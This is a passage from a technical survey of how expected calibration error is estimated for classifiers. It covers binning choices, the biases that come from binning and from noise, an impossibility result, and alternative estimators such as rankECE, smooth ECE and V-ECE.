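Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals. Their boundaries are the same for every classifier, but predictions are often spread unevenly across them. With 15 bins, the lowest 7 are always empty for a two-label classifier, because its confidence is never below 0.5. A very accurate classifier may put most of its predictions in the last bin, which runs from 0.933 to 1. ECE pools predictions in that bin with confidence values of 0.94 and 0.999, even though these values imply error rates of 6 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

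Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are common and wide where they are rare. The screening study *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* used 15 of them to avoid empty bins at high confidence. However, a wide bin can hide the miscalibration of a few unusual predictions. With two equal-mass bins, the example's 10 underconfident predictions would share a bin with the 40 overconfident ones, and the ECE would be 0.04.

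The choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins can change which recalibration method looks better. *h-calibration* (2025) compares many methods using both kinds of bins. Two of them are histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on the calibration set, and Bayesian binning into quantiles, which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015 and which averages over many such binnings. Histogram binning had the lower ECE of the two with equal-width bins (0.044 against 0.049) but the higher ECE with equal-mass bins (0.062 against 0.057). Temperature scaling had an ECE of about 0.019 with both kinds of bins.

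ECE also depends on the number of bins. With one bin, it is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro's alternative way of fitting the temperature makes these two equal on the calibration set, so the one-bin ECE on that set is zero. Splitting a bin never lowers the binned ECE and can raise it, because errors that cancelled in the larger bin may no longer cancel.

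Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet network with an accuracy of 64 per cent and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images, using equal-mass bins. With 15 bins, the root-mean-square error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. They found the same pattern with absolute gaps. However, an analyst cannot keep adding bins to a fixed sample, because with fewer predictions in each bin, chance differences between confidence and accuracy grow.

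No number of bins is right for every dataset, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that being free to choose the number lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or not. They think this is especially troublesome for regulators who want a universal standard. A reported ECE means little unless the reader knows the bins, and the ECEs of two classifiers are comparable only if the analyst used the same binning procedure for both.

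A binned ECE of zero means that accuracy equals mean confidence in every bin that contains predictions, but individual confidence values within a bin can still be miscalibrated. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* equates an ECE of 0 with perfect calibration, which is correct for the population ECE but not for the version with ten equal-width bins that the paper uses to evaluate predictions about genetic mutations.

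### Absolute, squared and maximum gaps

For fixed bins, ECE, the root-mean-square error and MCE are all zero exactly when no occupied bin has a gap. They differ in how they combine the gaps. A classifier with a gap of 0.09 in every bin would score 0.09 on all three measures. The classifier in the example has the same ECE, but its root-mean-square error is 0.107 and its MCE is 0.25.

With absolute differences, a gap of 0.25 in a bin of 10 predictions counts as much as a gap of 0.05 in a bin of 50. Squaring makes the larger gap count five times as much as the smaller one. MCE depends only on the largest gap, however few predictions are in that bin. None of the three measures distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

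Guo and colleagues recommend the maximum for high-risk applications and present MCE as an estimate of the worst level error. If the population maximum were zero, no confidence value would have a level error. The binned maximum only limits the average error in each bin, and its estimate can be very noisy. On CIFAR-10, Bayesian binning into quantiles lowered LeNet's ECE from 3.0 to 1.6 per cent but raised its MCE from 8 to 82 per cent. A single wrong prediction with confidence 0.82, alone in its bin, would produce a gap of that size. Guo and colleagues caution that MCE seems very sensitive to the binning and is less suited to small test sets.

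The abbreviation MCE can also mislead, since Kumar and colleagues use it for "marginal calibration error", a version of the class-wise error described below.

### Top-label, class-wise and full-vector calibration

The versions of ECE described so far check only the probability of the predicted label. They are forms of top-label ECE, which *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) calls perhaps the most commonly reported version for more than two labels. Top-label ECE reduces any classification problem to the yes-or-no question of whether the prediction was correct. If its population value is zero, 80 per cent of all predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct.

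A classifier can have a top-label ECE of 0 and still be miscalibrated for individual labels. Suppose an email filter predicts "spam" with confidence 0.8 on half of all messages and "legitimate" with confidence 0.8 on the other half. Its spam predictions are right 90 per cent of the time and its legitimate predictions 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy at confidence 0.8 is therefore 80 per cent, and the top-label ECE is 0. But messages with a spam probability of 0.8 are spam 90 per cent of the time, and those with a spam probability of 0.2 are spam 30 per cent of the time. The original ECE of Naeini and colleagues, which checks the probability of one label, is therefore 0.10.

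The TorchMetrics documentation describes its measure for two labels as top-label calibration error, which bins the confidence of the predicted label, but its worked example bins the probability of the positive label. The maximum gap in that example is 0.317, and it would be 0.29 if the confidence of the predicted label were binned instead.

Class-wise ECE performs the check for every label. If Cₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to label k, and there are K labels, Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, define it as

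class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ E[ |P(Y = k | Cₖ) − Cₖ| ].

The difference between top-label and class-wise ECE matters when someone acts on a label that is not the most likely one. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a benign tumour a 50 per cent chance and an aggressive cancer 10 per cent. Top-label ECE ignores the 10 per cent, although the treatment may depend on it. Methods can also rank differently on the two measures. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which temperature scaling had better top-label calibration but worse class-wise calibration than vector scaling, which gives each label its own scaling factor.

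Class-wise ECE values are not comparable with top-label ones. The predicted probabilities and the true frequencies each sum to 1 over the K labels, so the class-wise ECE cannot exceed 2/K. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, no classifier can have a class-wise ECE above 0.002.

A class-wise ECE of zero does not guarantee that the probabilities are correct in combination. Suppose the filter has three labels, spam, newsletter and personal, and always gives them the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one of the six possible orders, each equally often. In three of the orders (spam, newsletter, personal; newsletter, personal, spam; and personal, spam, newsletter), the top label is correct 70 per cent of the time and the runner-up 20 per cent. In the other three, the top label is correct 50 per cent of the time and the runner-up 40 per cent. The last label is correct 10 per cent of the time in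 every order. Each label receives each probability in two of the orders, and its average frequency across those two equals that probability. Both the top-label and the class-wise ECE are therefore zero, even though the probabilities of the top two labels are wrong in every order.

Full-vector calibration, which Panchenko and colleagues call strong calibration, would reveal the problem. It compares the whole list of probabilities, C, with the label frequencies among inputs that received exactly that list:

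full-vector ECE = E[ ‖P(Y | C) − C‖ ],

where the double bars denote a distance between two lists, such as the sum of the absolute differences. With that distance, the three-label filter has a full-vector ECE of 0.2. A value of zero guarantees that the top-label and class-wise population ECEs are zero too.

With many labels, however, the full-vector ECE is very hard to estimate. Panchenko and colleagues explain that this would require knowing the label frequencies for every possible list of probabilities, and anyone who knew those could recalibrate the classifier perfectly. Researchers therefore use the weaker versions instead, which need only one probability at a time.

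Even full-vector calibration averages over all inputs that receive the same probabilities, so errors on individual inputs can cancel out and go undetected, as with the known advertisers and unknown senders in the earlier example.

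## Why the estimated ECE is biased

An estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value. The estimated ECE has two biases relative to the population ECE. Calibration errors that cancel within a bin make the estimate too low, while chance differences between accuracy and confidence make it too high.

### Binning hides error

Let r(p) = p − c(p) be the signed level error, which is positive where the classifier is overconfident. The population ECE is the average of |r|. Binning takes the average of r within each bin first and the absolute value afterwards, so positive and negative errors offset each other. An average never exceeds in size the average of the sizes, so in every bin

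|E[r | bin m]| ≤ E[ |r| | bin m ].

Multiplying both sides by the bin's share of predictions, wₘ, and summing over the bins gives the binned ECE on the left and the population ECE on the right. The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to every convex function, so Kumar and colleagues get the same result for squared gaps.

The two sides are equal if all the errors in a bin have the same sign. Binning therefore does not lower the measured calibration error of a classifier that is overconfident at every confidence value. Recalibration tends to remove the general overconfidence and leave smaller errors in both directions, so errors are more likely to cancel in a recalibrated classifier than in the original.

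Kumar and colleagues construct a case with a binned error of 0 in which every confidence value is very close to 0.5. For example, confidence might be spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, with a single bin covering that range. Predictions below 0.5 are always right, and those above 0.5 are always wrong. The bin's accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.5, so the binned ECE is 0. But the level accuracy is 1 or 0 at every confidence value, so every level error is at least 0.49. A bin boundary at 0.5 would reveal the error, but the same construction can be repeated inside each new bin, so it works for any set of bins that an analyst fixes in advance.

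In this example accuracy falls as confidence rises, which seems unlikely for a trained classifier. But the problem can occur even if accuracy is required to rise with confidence. If the predictions below 0.5 are always wrong and those above it always right, the bin still has a gap of 0 and level errors of at least 0.49. The requirement is more useful when each of B bins holds the same share of predictions. Accuracy can then rise by at most 1 across all the bins, so it cannot vary much inside many of them, and the hidden error is at most 1/B. With 15 bins, this limit is about 0.07, which is still larger than many reported ECEs.

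Chatterjee and Barber give a less extreme example, in which accuracy alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below confidence as confidence rises. If accuracy completes 1,000 such cycles and the analyst uses ten bins, the root-mean-square calibration error is 0.2 without binning but at most 0.02 with it.

Real classifiers may not behave like any of these examples, but an ImageNet test by Kumar and colleagues suggests that binning hides calibration error in practice too. They recalibrated a VGG16 network on 20,000 images using Platt scaling, which passes the confidence through a fitted S-shaped curve, and chose the bins on another 5,000 images. The measured error was 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

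The increase was larger than the 90 per cent confidence intervals could explain, and it also appeared with equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, the results with absolute gaps were inconclusive. Only 8,000 images were available for the measurement, and the network was 93 per cent accurate, so the error being measured was much smaller.

### Sampling noise adds error

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier almost never has an estimated ECE of 0. Suppose a bin contains m predictions, all with confidence p, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The observed accuracy has mean p and standard deviation

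σ = √(p(1 − p) / m).

For large m, the difference between accuracy and confidence approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0. The average absolute value of such a variable is σ√(2/π), so the expected gap is

√(2p(1 − p) / (πm)).

For a perfectly calibrated bin with confidence 0.8, the expected absolute gap between measured accuracy and confidence is about 0.032 with 100 predictions and 0.010 with 1,000. Halving the gap takes four times as many predictions. The measured accuracy is too high in some samples and too low in others, but ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these errors add up across bins instead of cancelling.

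Noise biases the estimate less when the bin is badly miscalibrated. If the true gap is much larger than σ, the measured gap rarely has the wrong sign, so samples that overstate the gap offset those that understate it. The table gives the average measured gap, under the normal approximation, for overconfident predictions with confidence 0.8.

| True gap | Average measured gap, 100 predictions | Average measured gap, 1,000 predictions |
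|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In a bin of 100 predictions, the average measured gap is only 0.005 larger when the true gap is 0.02 than when the bin is calibrated. The measured gap in a single calibrated bin has a standard deviation of about 0.024, so one bin of this size can hardly be used to distinguish the two cases.

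For squared gaps, by contrast, Chatterjee and Barber show that noise raises the average by an amount that depends on the variance of the outcomes in each bin, whether or not the bin is calibrated. With K bins and n predictions, this amount is at most K/n. For a calibrated model whose outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is close to K/(6n) when there are many predictions per bin. With 15 bins and 1,000 predictions, this is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05. Because the added amount has a simple form, an analyst can estimate and subtract it.

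This noise also affects the ImageNet test, because finer bins contain fewer images. If p(1 − p) averages about 0.12 over the 25,000 test images, a calibrated model would have a measured root-mean-square error of roughly 0.008 with 15 bins and 0.022 with 100. Some of the increase that Kumar and colleagues measured could therefore come from noise, unless their estimate corrects for it. On the same assumption, noise alone would raise the measured error from 0.02 to 0.04 only with more than 250 bins.

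### Simulations with a known calibration error

With real data, nobody can check an estimated ECE against the true value, because the true accuracy at each confidence level is unknown. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, avoided this problem by simulating classifiers that resemble real ones. For each of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, they fitted one curve to the distribution of the network's confidence values and another to its accuracy as a function of confidence. They treated these curves as the truth, so they could compute the true calibration error exactly. They then drew 1,000 artificial datasets from the curves, estimated the error on each with 15 bins, and compared the average estimate with the true value. They used root-mean-square gaps instead of absolute ones, so their figures are not strictly ECEs,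 but the same two biases affect both measures.

The estimate was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, depending on the sample size and the number of bins. In further simulations that varied the true error, the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers, as the table above would suggest. With 5,000 predictions, the estimate for a calibrated classifier could still be off by 2 percentage points. With 200 predictions, an estimate of 12 per cent could correspond to a true error of 5 or 8 per cent, depending on how the confidence values were distributed. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would therefore not fully correct the bias.

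Equal-mass bins gave less biased ECE estimates than equal-width bins on all three image datasets. The difference was largest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks assign most images in these two datasets a confidence close to 1, so the equal-width bins at lower confidence contain few predictions and their observed accuracy is very noisy.

Noise also makes small errors hard to detect. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test that wrongly reports miscalibration in 5 per cent of calibrated classifiers. The test needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a calibration error of 2 per cent, and with fewer than 500 it reliably detected only errors above 10 per cent. Reported ECEs for recalibrated networks are often 1 or 2 per cent, so a test set of a few thousand images may be too small to show whether any miscalibration remains.

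The bias in the estimated ECE depends on the classifier, so it can distort comparisons between classifiers. Histogram binning outputs only a few distinct confidence values, so few errors can cancel within the bins used for evaluation. More errors can cancel with temperature scaling, which outputs a continuous range of values. The same bins can therefore understate the error of temperature scaling by more than that of histogram binning.

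Roelofs and colleagues tested how much this bias matters when someone uses the estimate to choose a recalibration method. For each of the ten networks, they compared histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as confidence rises. Choosing by the usual binned estimate gave the same method as choosing by the fitted curves for only three of the ten networks, while choosing at random would match the curves for 3.3 on average. The alternative estimator they propose matched the curves for seven.

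Ten networks are a small sample, and the fitted curves do not describe real networks exactly. The curves also always rise with confidence. The alternative estimator makes the same assumption, so the comparison may favour it. But even if the curves are only roughly right, a low binned ECE was poor evidence that one of these methods was better than the others.

### The trade-off over the number of bins

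Finer bins hide less error but are noisier. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived a limit on the two biases together. For B equal-width bins and n predictions, the average distance between the estimated ECE and the population ECE is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

The first term limits the binning bias, assuming that the level accuracy changes smoothly, by at most L times any change in confidence. Inside a bin of width 1/B, confidence varies by at most 1/B and accuracy by at most L/B, so little error can cancel. The second term limits the sampling bias and does not need this assumption. Futami and Fujisawa also assume that there are two labels, which could be "right" and "wrong", and that confidence varies continuously. Equal-mass bins have a similar limit.

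The limit is smallest when B grows in proportion to n^(1/3), and it then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3). If L = 1 and n = 10,000, the best number of bins is about 49, which gives a limit of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for 15 bins. Reducing the limit to a tenth takes a thousand times as many predictions. Futami and Fujisawa note that no method of estimating the level accuracy can improve on this rate under the same smoothness assumption. If the accuracy is smoother than they assume, some other methods can improve on the rate, but binning still can't.

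These limits can be well above the actual bias. For a calibrated classifier with confidence near 0.8 and 10,000 predictions spread equally over 15 bins, the sampling term is 0.046, while the noise formula for a single bin gives an actual bias of about 0.012. The limits are therefore more useful for showing how the number of bins should grow than for correcting a reported ECE. Even then, the best number of bins depends on L, which is unknown for a real classifier.

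We also can't say in general whether an estimated ECE is too high or too low. Futami and Fujisawa prove that the estimated ECE is on average at least as high as the binned ECE. The binned ECE, however, is at most as high as the population ECE. The two biases may cancel exactly for some number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found a least biased number of bins for every sample size, and it grew with the sample size. But it also depended on the distribution of confidence values and on the true accuracy at each value, which the analyst is trying to find out.

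Chatterjee and Barber compared several rules for choosing the number of bins on four ready-made classifiers that predict whether an Amazon review is positive. For samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, they compared the average squared gap with a noise-corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews. With one bin for every 20 predictions, the estimate stayed too high even in the largest samples, because the number of predictions per bin never grew. Ten bins worked well for only two of the four classifiers. Setting the number of bins to n^(1/3) gives the best long-run rate but still left a noticeable bias for two classifiers, so that rate does not guarantee a good estimate from a few thousand predictions.

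### No estimator works for every distribution

Better binning cannot remove the problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber prove this for the squared population ECE, E[(p(X) − c(p(X)))²], by adapting an argument from the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Suppose a model's possible outputs include every value in some interval around v. Then for any estimator and any sample size, there are data distributions for which the estimator's bias comes as close as one likes to

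v(1 − v)/2

or exceeds it. At v = 0.5 this is 0.125. Since the squared ECE of a calibrated model is 0, and that of a model that says 0.5 when every outcome is predictable is 0.25, an estimator can do no better in the worst case than to give the midpoint every time.

The proof compares two distributions. In the first, all confidence values are close to v and the model is calibrated, so its squared ECE is 0. The second consists of a very large number M of labelled examples drawn from the first and treated as the entire population. Each confidence value in this population belongs to a single example with a fixed label, so the accuracy at that value is either 0 or 1. The squared ECE is then the average squared difference between label and confidence, which is about v(1 − v).

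A sample of n examples from the list looks just like a sample from the first distribution unless it contains the same example twice. The probability of a repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2M), which is 0.5 per cent for 10,000 examples from a list of 10 billion, and a long enough list makes it arbitrarily small. The estimator's average is therefore practically the same for both distributions, but the true values differ by v(1 − v), so the average must be wrong by at least half that difference for one of them. For absolute gaps, the true values are 0 and about 2v(1 − v), so the same argument gives a bias of v(1 − v), or 0.25 at v = 0.5.

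If there are finitely many possible inputs, we can eventually tell which distribution is the real one from repeated inputs. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), this can require a number of examples on the order of the square root of the number of possible inputs. A trillion possible inputs would require about a million labelled examples, and there are far more than a trillion possible photographs.

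An estimate can still be accurate despite the theorem. Chatterjee and Barber also prove that for any single model and distribution, there is an estimator that converges to the squared ECE as the sample grows. But no single sample size is large enough for every distribution, so without further assumptions nobody can say how close a given estimate is.

The theorem also does not apply to a classifier that gives only a few distinct confidence values, since each value then occurs many times. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows that any recalibration method that guarantees a low ECE for every distribution must usually output a step function. Maps that rise continuously, such as Platt scaling, cannot have this guarantee.

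These results weaken the premise that ECE, unlike the worst pointwise error, can be measured with class labels. With enough data, we can use class labels to show that the population ECE is large, because the binned ECE is a lower bound on it. But if confidence varies continuously, we cannot use them to show that the population ECE is small without assuming something about how accuracy changes with confidence. The same limitation applies to the worst pointwise error.

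The remaining difference is that estimating the population ECE requires assuming that accuracy varies smoothly with a single number, the confidence, while estimating the pointwise error requires assuming that it varies smoothly with the whole input. In one dimension, Barber's rate for nearest-neighbour estimates becomes n^(−1/3), the same rate that Futami and Fujisawa find for ECE. With 50,000 examples, this factor is 0.03 in one dimension and 0.996 for a small colour image. Jang and colleagues were therefore right that ECE is much easier to estimate than the worst pointwise error, but wrong to suggest that labels alone are enough.

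### Small changes in confidence, large changes in ECE

The population ECE can also jump when the classifier hardly changes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* illustrates this with two equally common inputs, a and b. The correct label is always 0 for a and always 1 for b. If the classifier gives both inputs a 0.5 probability of having label 1, half of the inputs with that prediction have label 1, so the ECE is 0.

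Now suppose the classifier gives 0.499 to a and 0.501 to b. Each probability belongs to only one input, so inputs with probability 0.499 never have label 1 and those with 0.501 always do. The level error is 0.499 in both cases, so the ECE is 0.499, although neither probability has moved by more than 0.001. Top-label ECE rises by the same amount, because the classifier now predicts both labels correctly but with a confidence of only 0.501.

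The Brier score for label 1 improves only slightly, from 0.250 to 0.249, because both probabilities have moved towards the correct labels. The ECE gets much worse because the difference between 0.499 and 0.501 now identifies each input perfectly, and a classifier that can tell the inputs apart should be far more confident.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) credits earlier work with noticing these jumps and observes that they also undermine common ways of estimating ECE. The second classifier's binned ECE is 0.499 if there is a bin boundary at 0.5, but 0 if both probabilities are in the same bin. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals turns both 0.499 and 0.501 into 0.50, which lowers the population ECE from 0.499 to 0. This sensitivity also complicates minimising ECE by adjusting a classifier in small steps.

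## Estimators that correct or replace the bins

Researchers have proposed several estimators of calibration error that are less biased than the usual binned formula. Some keep the bins and subtract the noise, or choose the number of bins from the data. Others compare predictions of similar confidence directly, or measure a different quantity that does not jump when confidence changes slightly. The impossibility result for continuous confidence applies to every estimator of the population ECE, so each one either relies on an assumption about the level accuracy c(p) or may miss part of the error.

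### Subtracting the noise from squared gaps

The amount that noise adds to a squared gap is, on average, the variance of the observed accuracy. For a bin of nₘ predictions with the same confidence and true accuracy a, this is a(1 − a)/nₘ. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of this variance from every bin:

debiased squared ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) [ (accₘ − confₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1) ].

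The denominator is nₘ − 1 because accₘ(1 − accₘ) is slightly smaller than a(1 − a) on average, and dividing by nₘ − 1 corrects this exactly.

In the earlier example with 100 predictions, the bin of ten predictions has a squared gap of 0.0625 and a variance term of 0.8 × 0.2 / 9 = 0.0178. Subtracting each bin's variance term for all three bins lowers the total from 0.0115 to 0.0065, and its square root from 0.107 to 0.080.

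Kumar and colleagues took this estimator from meteorology and worked out how much data it saves. For a classifier that outputs B distinct confidence values, none of them too rare, the uncorrected estimator needs a sample roughly proportional to B to come within 50 per cent of the true squared error, while the debiased estimator needs one roughly proportional to √B. With 100 values, the factor is 10 instead of 100. The debiased estimator needs less data because the bins' upward biases add up, whereas the random errors left after the correction partly cancel.

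The correction does not account for errors that cancel within a bin. If confidence varies continuously, the debiased estimator still estimates the binned error, which may be far below the population value. The estimate can also be negative when the classifier is well calibrated.

Absolute gaps have no equally exact correction. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a classifier that always gives a probability of 0.5. If the true frequency is a, the average of any estimator based on n labels is a polynomial in a. The squared error (a − 0.5)² is also a polynomial, so an estimator can match it on average. The absolute error |a − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, which no polynomial has, so every estimator is biased for some a. Kumar and colleagues proposed an approximate correction for absolute gaps that worked well in their experiments, but they had no proof that it works in general.

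### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the monotone sweep, which does not require fixing the number of bins in advance. It starts with two bins that hold equal numbers of predictions and adds one bin at a time. As soon as any bin has a lower accuracy than the bin before it, the sweep returns to the previous number of bins and uses that number to compute the calibration error.

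The method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it treats any observed fall as noise and a sign that the bins have become too small. Roelofs and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on log loss should have this property given enough data. Their argument is about ideal training, and an analyst testing whether a particular classifier is poorly calibrated may not want to assume the property holds.

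If the assumption is false, the sweep can miss a large error. The earlier classifier, whose confidence lies between 0.49 and 0.51, is always right below 0.5 and always wrong above it. With two bins, accuracy falls from 1 to 0 as confidence rises, so the sweep returns to a single bin. The estimate is then close to 0, although the error at every confidence level is at least 0.49.

In simulations based on real networks, the sweep's average absolute bias was about 30 per cent smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins. Its advantage was largest in small samples. For perfectly calibrated classifiers, the debiased estimator was less biased because the sweep still sums absolute gaps, which cannot be negative. Roelofs and colleagues call the choice between the two "splitting hairs", since both were clearly better than the usual equal-width bins.

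### Kernel estimators

A kernel estimator has no bin boundaries. Let yᵢ be 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. To estimate the accuracy at confidence pᵢ, the estimator averages the outcomes of all the other predictions, with weights that shrink as their confidence moves away from pᵢ:

ĉ(pᵢ) = Σⱼ K(pᵢ, pⱼ) yⱼ ÷ Σⱼ K(pᵢ, pⱼ), with j ≠ i.

The function K is the kernel, and its width is the bandwidth. The estimated ECE is the average of |pᵢ − ĉ(pᵢ)|. The same method works for whole lists of probabilities, where bins become impractical.

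Choosing the bandwidth involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of bins, since a wide bandwidth hides errors and a narrow one adds noise. The estimator is therefore reliable only if c(p) changes little over a range that contains many predictions.

Roelofs and colleagues tested a kernel estimator from 2020. It had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers, but a much larger bias than any binned estimator for simulated versions of real networks. They suspect that its kernel and bandwidth rule suited the artificial example in the original paper, where the confidence values had a very different distribution.

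### Distance from calibration and smooth ECE

The population ECE can jump from 0 to 0.499 when two probabilities move by 0.001, and a better estimator would still reproduce that jump. Jarosław Błasiok and his co-authors proposed instead measuring the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to a classifier's probabilities that would make it calibrated.

In the earlier example with two inputs, moving the probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 to 0.5 makes the classifier calibrated, so its distance from calibration is 0.001. Changing every probability by at most 0.001 changes this distance by at most 0.001, so small adjustments cannot make it jump.

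ECE and distance from calibration can both be written in terms of residuals, which are outcomes minus predicted probabilities. Population ECE is the largest average we can get by multiplying each residual by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on the predicted probability. The best weight is 1 where the probability is too low and −1 where it is too high. Chatterjee and Barber explain that distance from calibration corresponds to the same calculation with one restriction, that the weight may not change faster than the probability. The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can then differ by at most 0.002, so the two residuals nearly cancel.

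Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran's smooth ECE is a related measure computable from a sample. As Berta and colleagues describe it, the calculation places each residual at its predicted probability, spreads it over nearby values with a bell-shaped curve of width σ, adds up the curves, and averages the absolute value of the result. Residuals of opposite sign cancel if they lie within about σ of each other. The calculation uses the σ that equals the resulting smooth ECE, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. For the two-input classifier, the smooth ECE is about 0.02.

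Spreading residuals out can cancel them but cannot increase their total size, so the smooth ECE of a whole population never exceeds its ECE. In a finite sample, noise can still push the smooth ECE above the population's ECE. Its main drawback is that it can be low even when errors at individual probability levels are large. The two-input classifier has a smooth ECE of 0.02, although inputs given a probability of 0.501 always have label 1.

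### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE estimates the squared ECE without bins, a bandwidth or any other setting. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the n predictions by confidence.
2. Compute the residual yᵢ − pᵢ of each prediction.
3. Multiply each residual by the next one in the sorted order.
4. Add up the n − 1 products and divide by n.

Suppose four predictions have confidence 0.70, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80, and only the third is correct. Their residuals are −0.70, −0.72, 0.25 and −0.80. The products of adjacent residuals are 0.504, −0.180 and −0.200, and their sum divided by 4 is 0.031.

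Neighbours in the sorted order are independent tests of the classifier at almost the same confidence p. Each residual averages c(p) − p, so the product of the two averages (c(p) − p)². This average is 0 for a calibrated classifier, and (−0.2)² = 0.04 for one that is right 60 per cent of the time at confidence 0.8. A squared bin gap also includes the product of each residual with itself, which is positive even for a calibrated classifier and causes the upward bias.

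On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared population ECE, whatever the distribution. Let rᵢ be the signed level error of the i-th prediction in the sorted order. Given the confidence values, the expected value of the i-th product is rᵢrᵢ₊₁, which is at most (rᵢ² + rᵢ₊₁²)/2. Adding up these bounds and dividing by n gives at most the mean of the rᵢ², whose expected value over samples is the squared ECE. A single estimate can still be above the true value, and it can also be negative.

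How far rankECE falls short depends on how irregular the level error is. Chatterjee and Barber measure this with total variation, V, which is the sum of all the rises and falls of the level error as confidence goes from 0 to 1. The average of rankECE is below the squared ECE by at most

(V + 1) / n.

If the level error rises from 0 to 0.1 and falls back to 0, V is 0.2, and with 1,000 predictions the shortfall is at most 0.0012. In the earlier example, where accuracy alternates 1,000 times between 0.2 above and 0.2 below confidence, V is about 800 and the squared ECE is 0.04. With 10,000 predictions, the limit on the shortfall is 0.08, which is larger than the squared ECE and therefore too large to be informative. With a million predictions, the limit falls to 0.0008.

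This fine resolution makes rankECE noisier than the debiased estimator. For a calibrated classifier with confidence near 0.8, Chatterjee and Barber's formula gives rankECE a standard deviation of about 0.16/√n, or 0.0016 with 10,000 predictions. A similar calculation for the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins gives about 0.00009. A root-mean-square error of 0.02 is 0.0004 when squared, which is a quarter of rankECE's standard deviation but more than four times the debiased estimator's. rankECE is therefore better at finding large errors that alternate in sign, and the debiased estimator at finding small errors that vary slowly with confidence.

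In the experiment with four classifiers of Amazon reviews, rankECE was closer on average to the reference value than the binned estimates were. Chatterjee and Barber plotted averages over 100 samples, which show bias better than they show the likely error of a single estimate. The reference value was also a binned estimate, so it left out any calibration errors that cancelled out within its bins.

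rankECE needs predictions that can be sorted along a line. It works for top-label confidence, but Chatterjee and Barber leave open how to extend it to whole lists of probabilities.

### V-ECE

Berta and colleagues treat calibration error as the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. For squared error, the earlier formula gives the expected Brier score at confidence p as the squared level error plus c(p)(1 − c(p)). The best recalibration map replaces p with c(p), which removes only the first term, so the average reduction in the Brier score is the squared ECE. The best map is unknown, but an analyst can fit a map to data and measure how much it lowers the score on other data. An imperfect map removes less loss than the best one, so the estimate is too low on average.

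No single proper loss gives the absolute ECE in this way, so Berta and colleagues let the loss depend on the original confidence. Each prediction contributes yᵢ − pᵢ if the fitted map raises its confidence and pᵢ − yᵢ if the map lowers it. The estimate is the average contribution.

Suppose predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 70 per cent of the time, and the map lowers their confidence. Correct predictions contribute −0.2 and wrong ones 0.8, so the average is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.10, which is the level error. Only the direction of the change matters, so the result is the same whether the map lowers 0.8 to 0.7 or to 0.1. If the map wrongly raised the confidence, the average would be −0.10. Mistakes about the direction are most likely where the classifier is nearly calibrated, and there they have little effect on the estimate.

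The usual binned ECE does the same calculation, but uses the outcomes in each bin both to choose the direction and to compute the average, so chance differences always count as error. V-ECE avoids this with five-fold cross-validation. It fits the map on four parts of the data, evaluates it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for evaluation. Because the direction is chosen without using the outcomes being averaged, the estimate is on average at most the population ECE.

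This lower bound requires no smoothness, but how close the estimate comes to the true value depends on the map. Berta and colleagues recommend temperature scaling followed by gradient boosting, which adds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors that remain after the earlier ones. Since every map gives a lower bound on average, they compared maps on real labels by checking which gave the highest estimates across many classifiers. This combination had the best average rank. Trying several maps on one dataset and reporting the highest value would be a mistake, because the choice would favour estimates that were high by chance.

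The cross-validated estimate can be negative, in which case Berta and colleagues report 0. Replacing a negative estimate with 0 always brings it closer to the true ECE, but it can make the average estimate slightly too high when the classifier is almost calibrated.

V-ECE can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, by averaging only the contributions in one direction, and it works for whole lists of probabilities. However, the impossibility result still applies. If accuracy varies so irregularly that no fitted map can learn the right directions, V-ECE will be near 0 even when the population ECE is large.

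### A benchmark with a known calibration error

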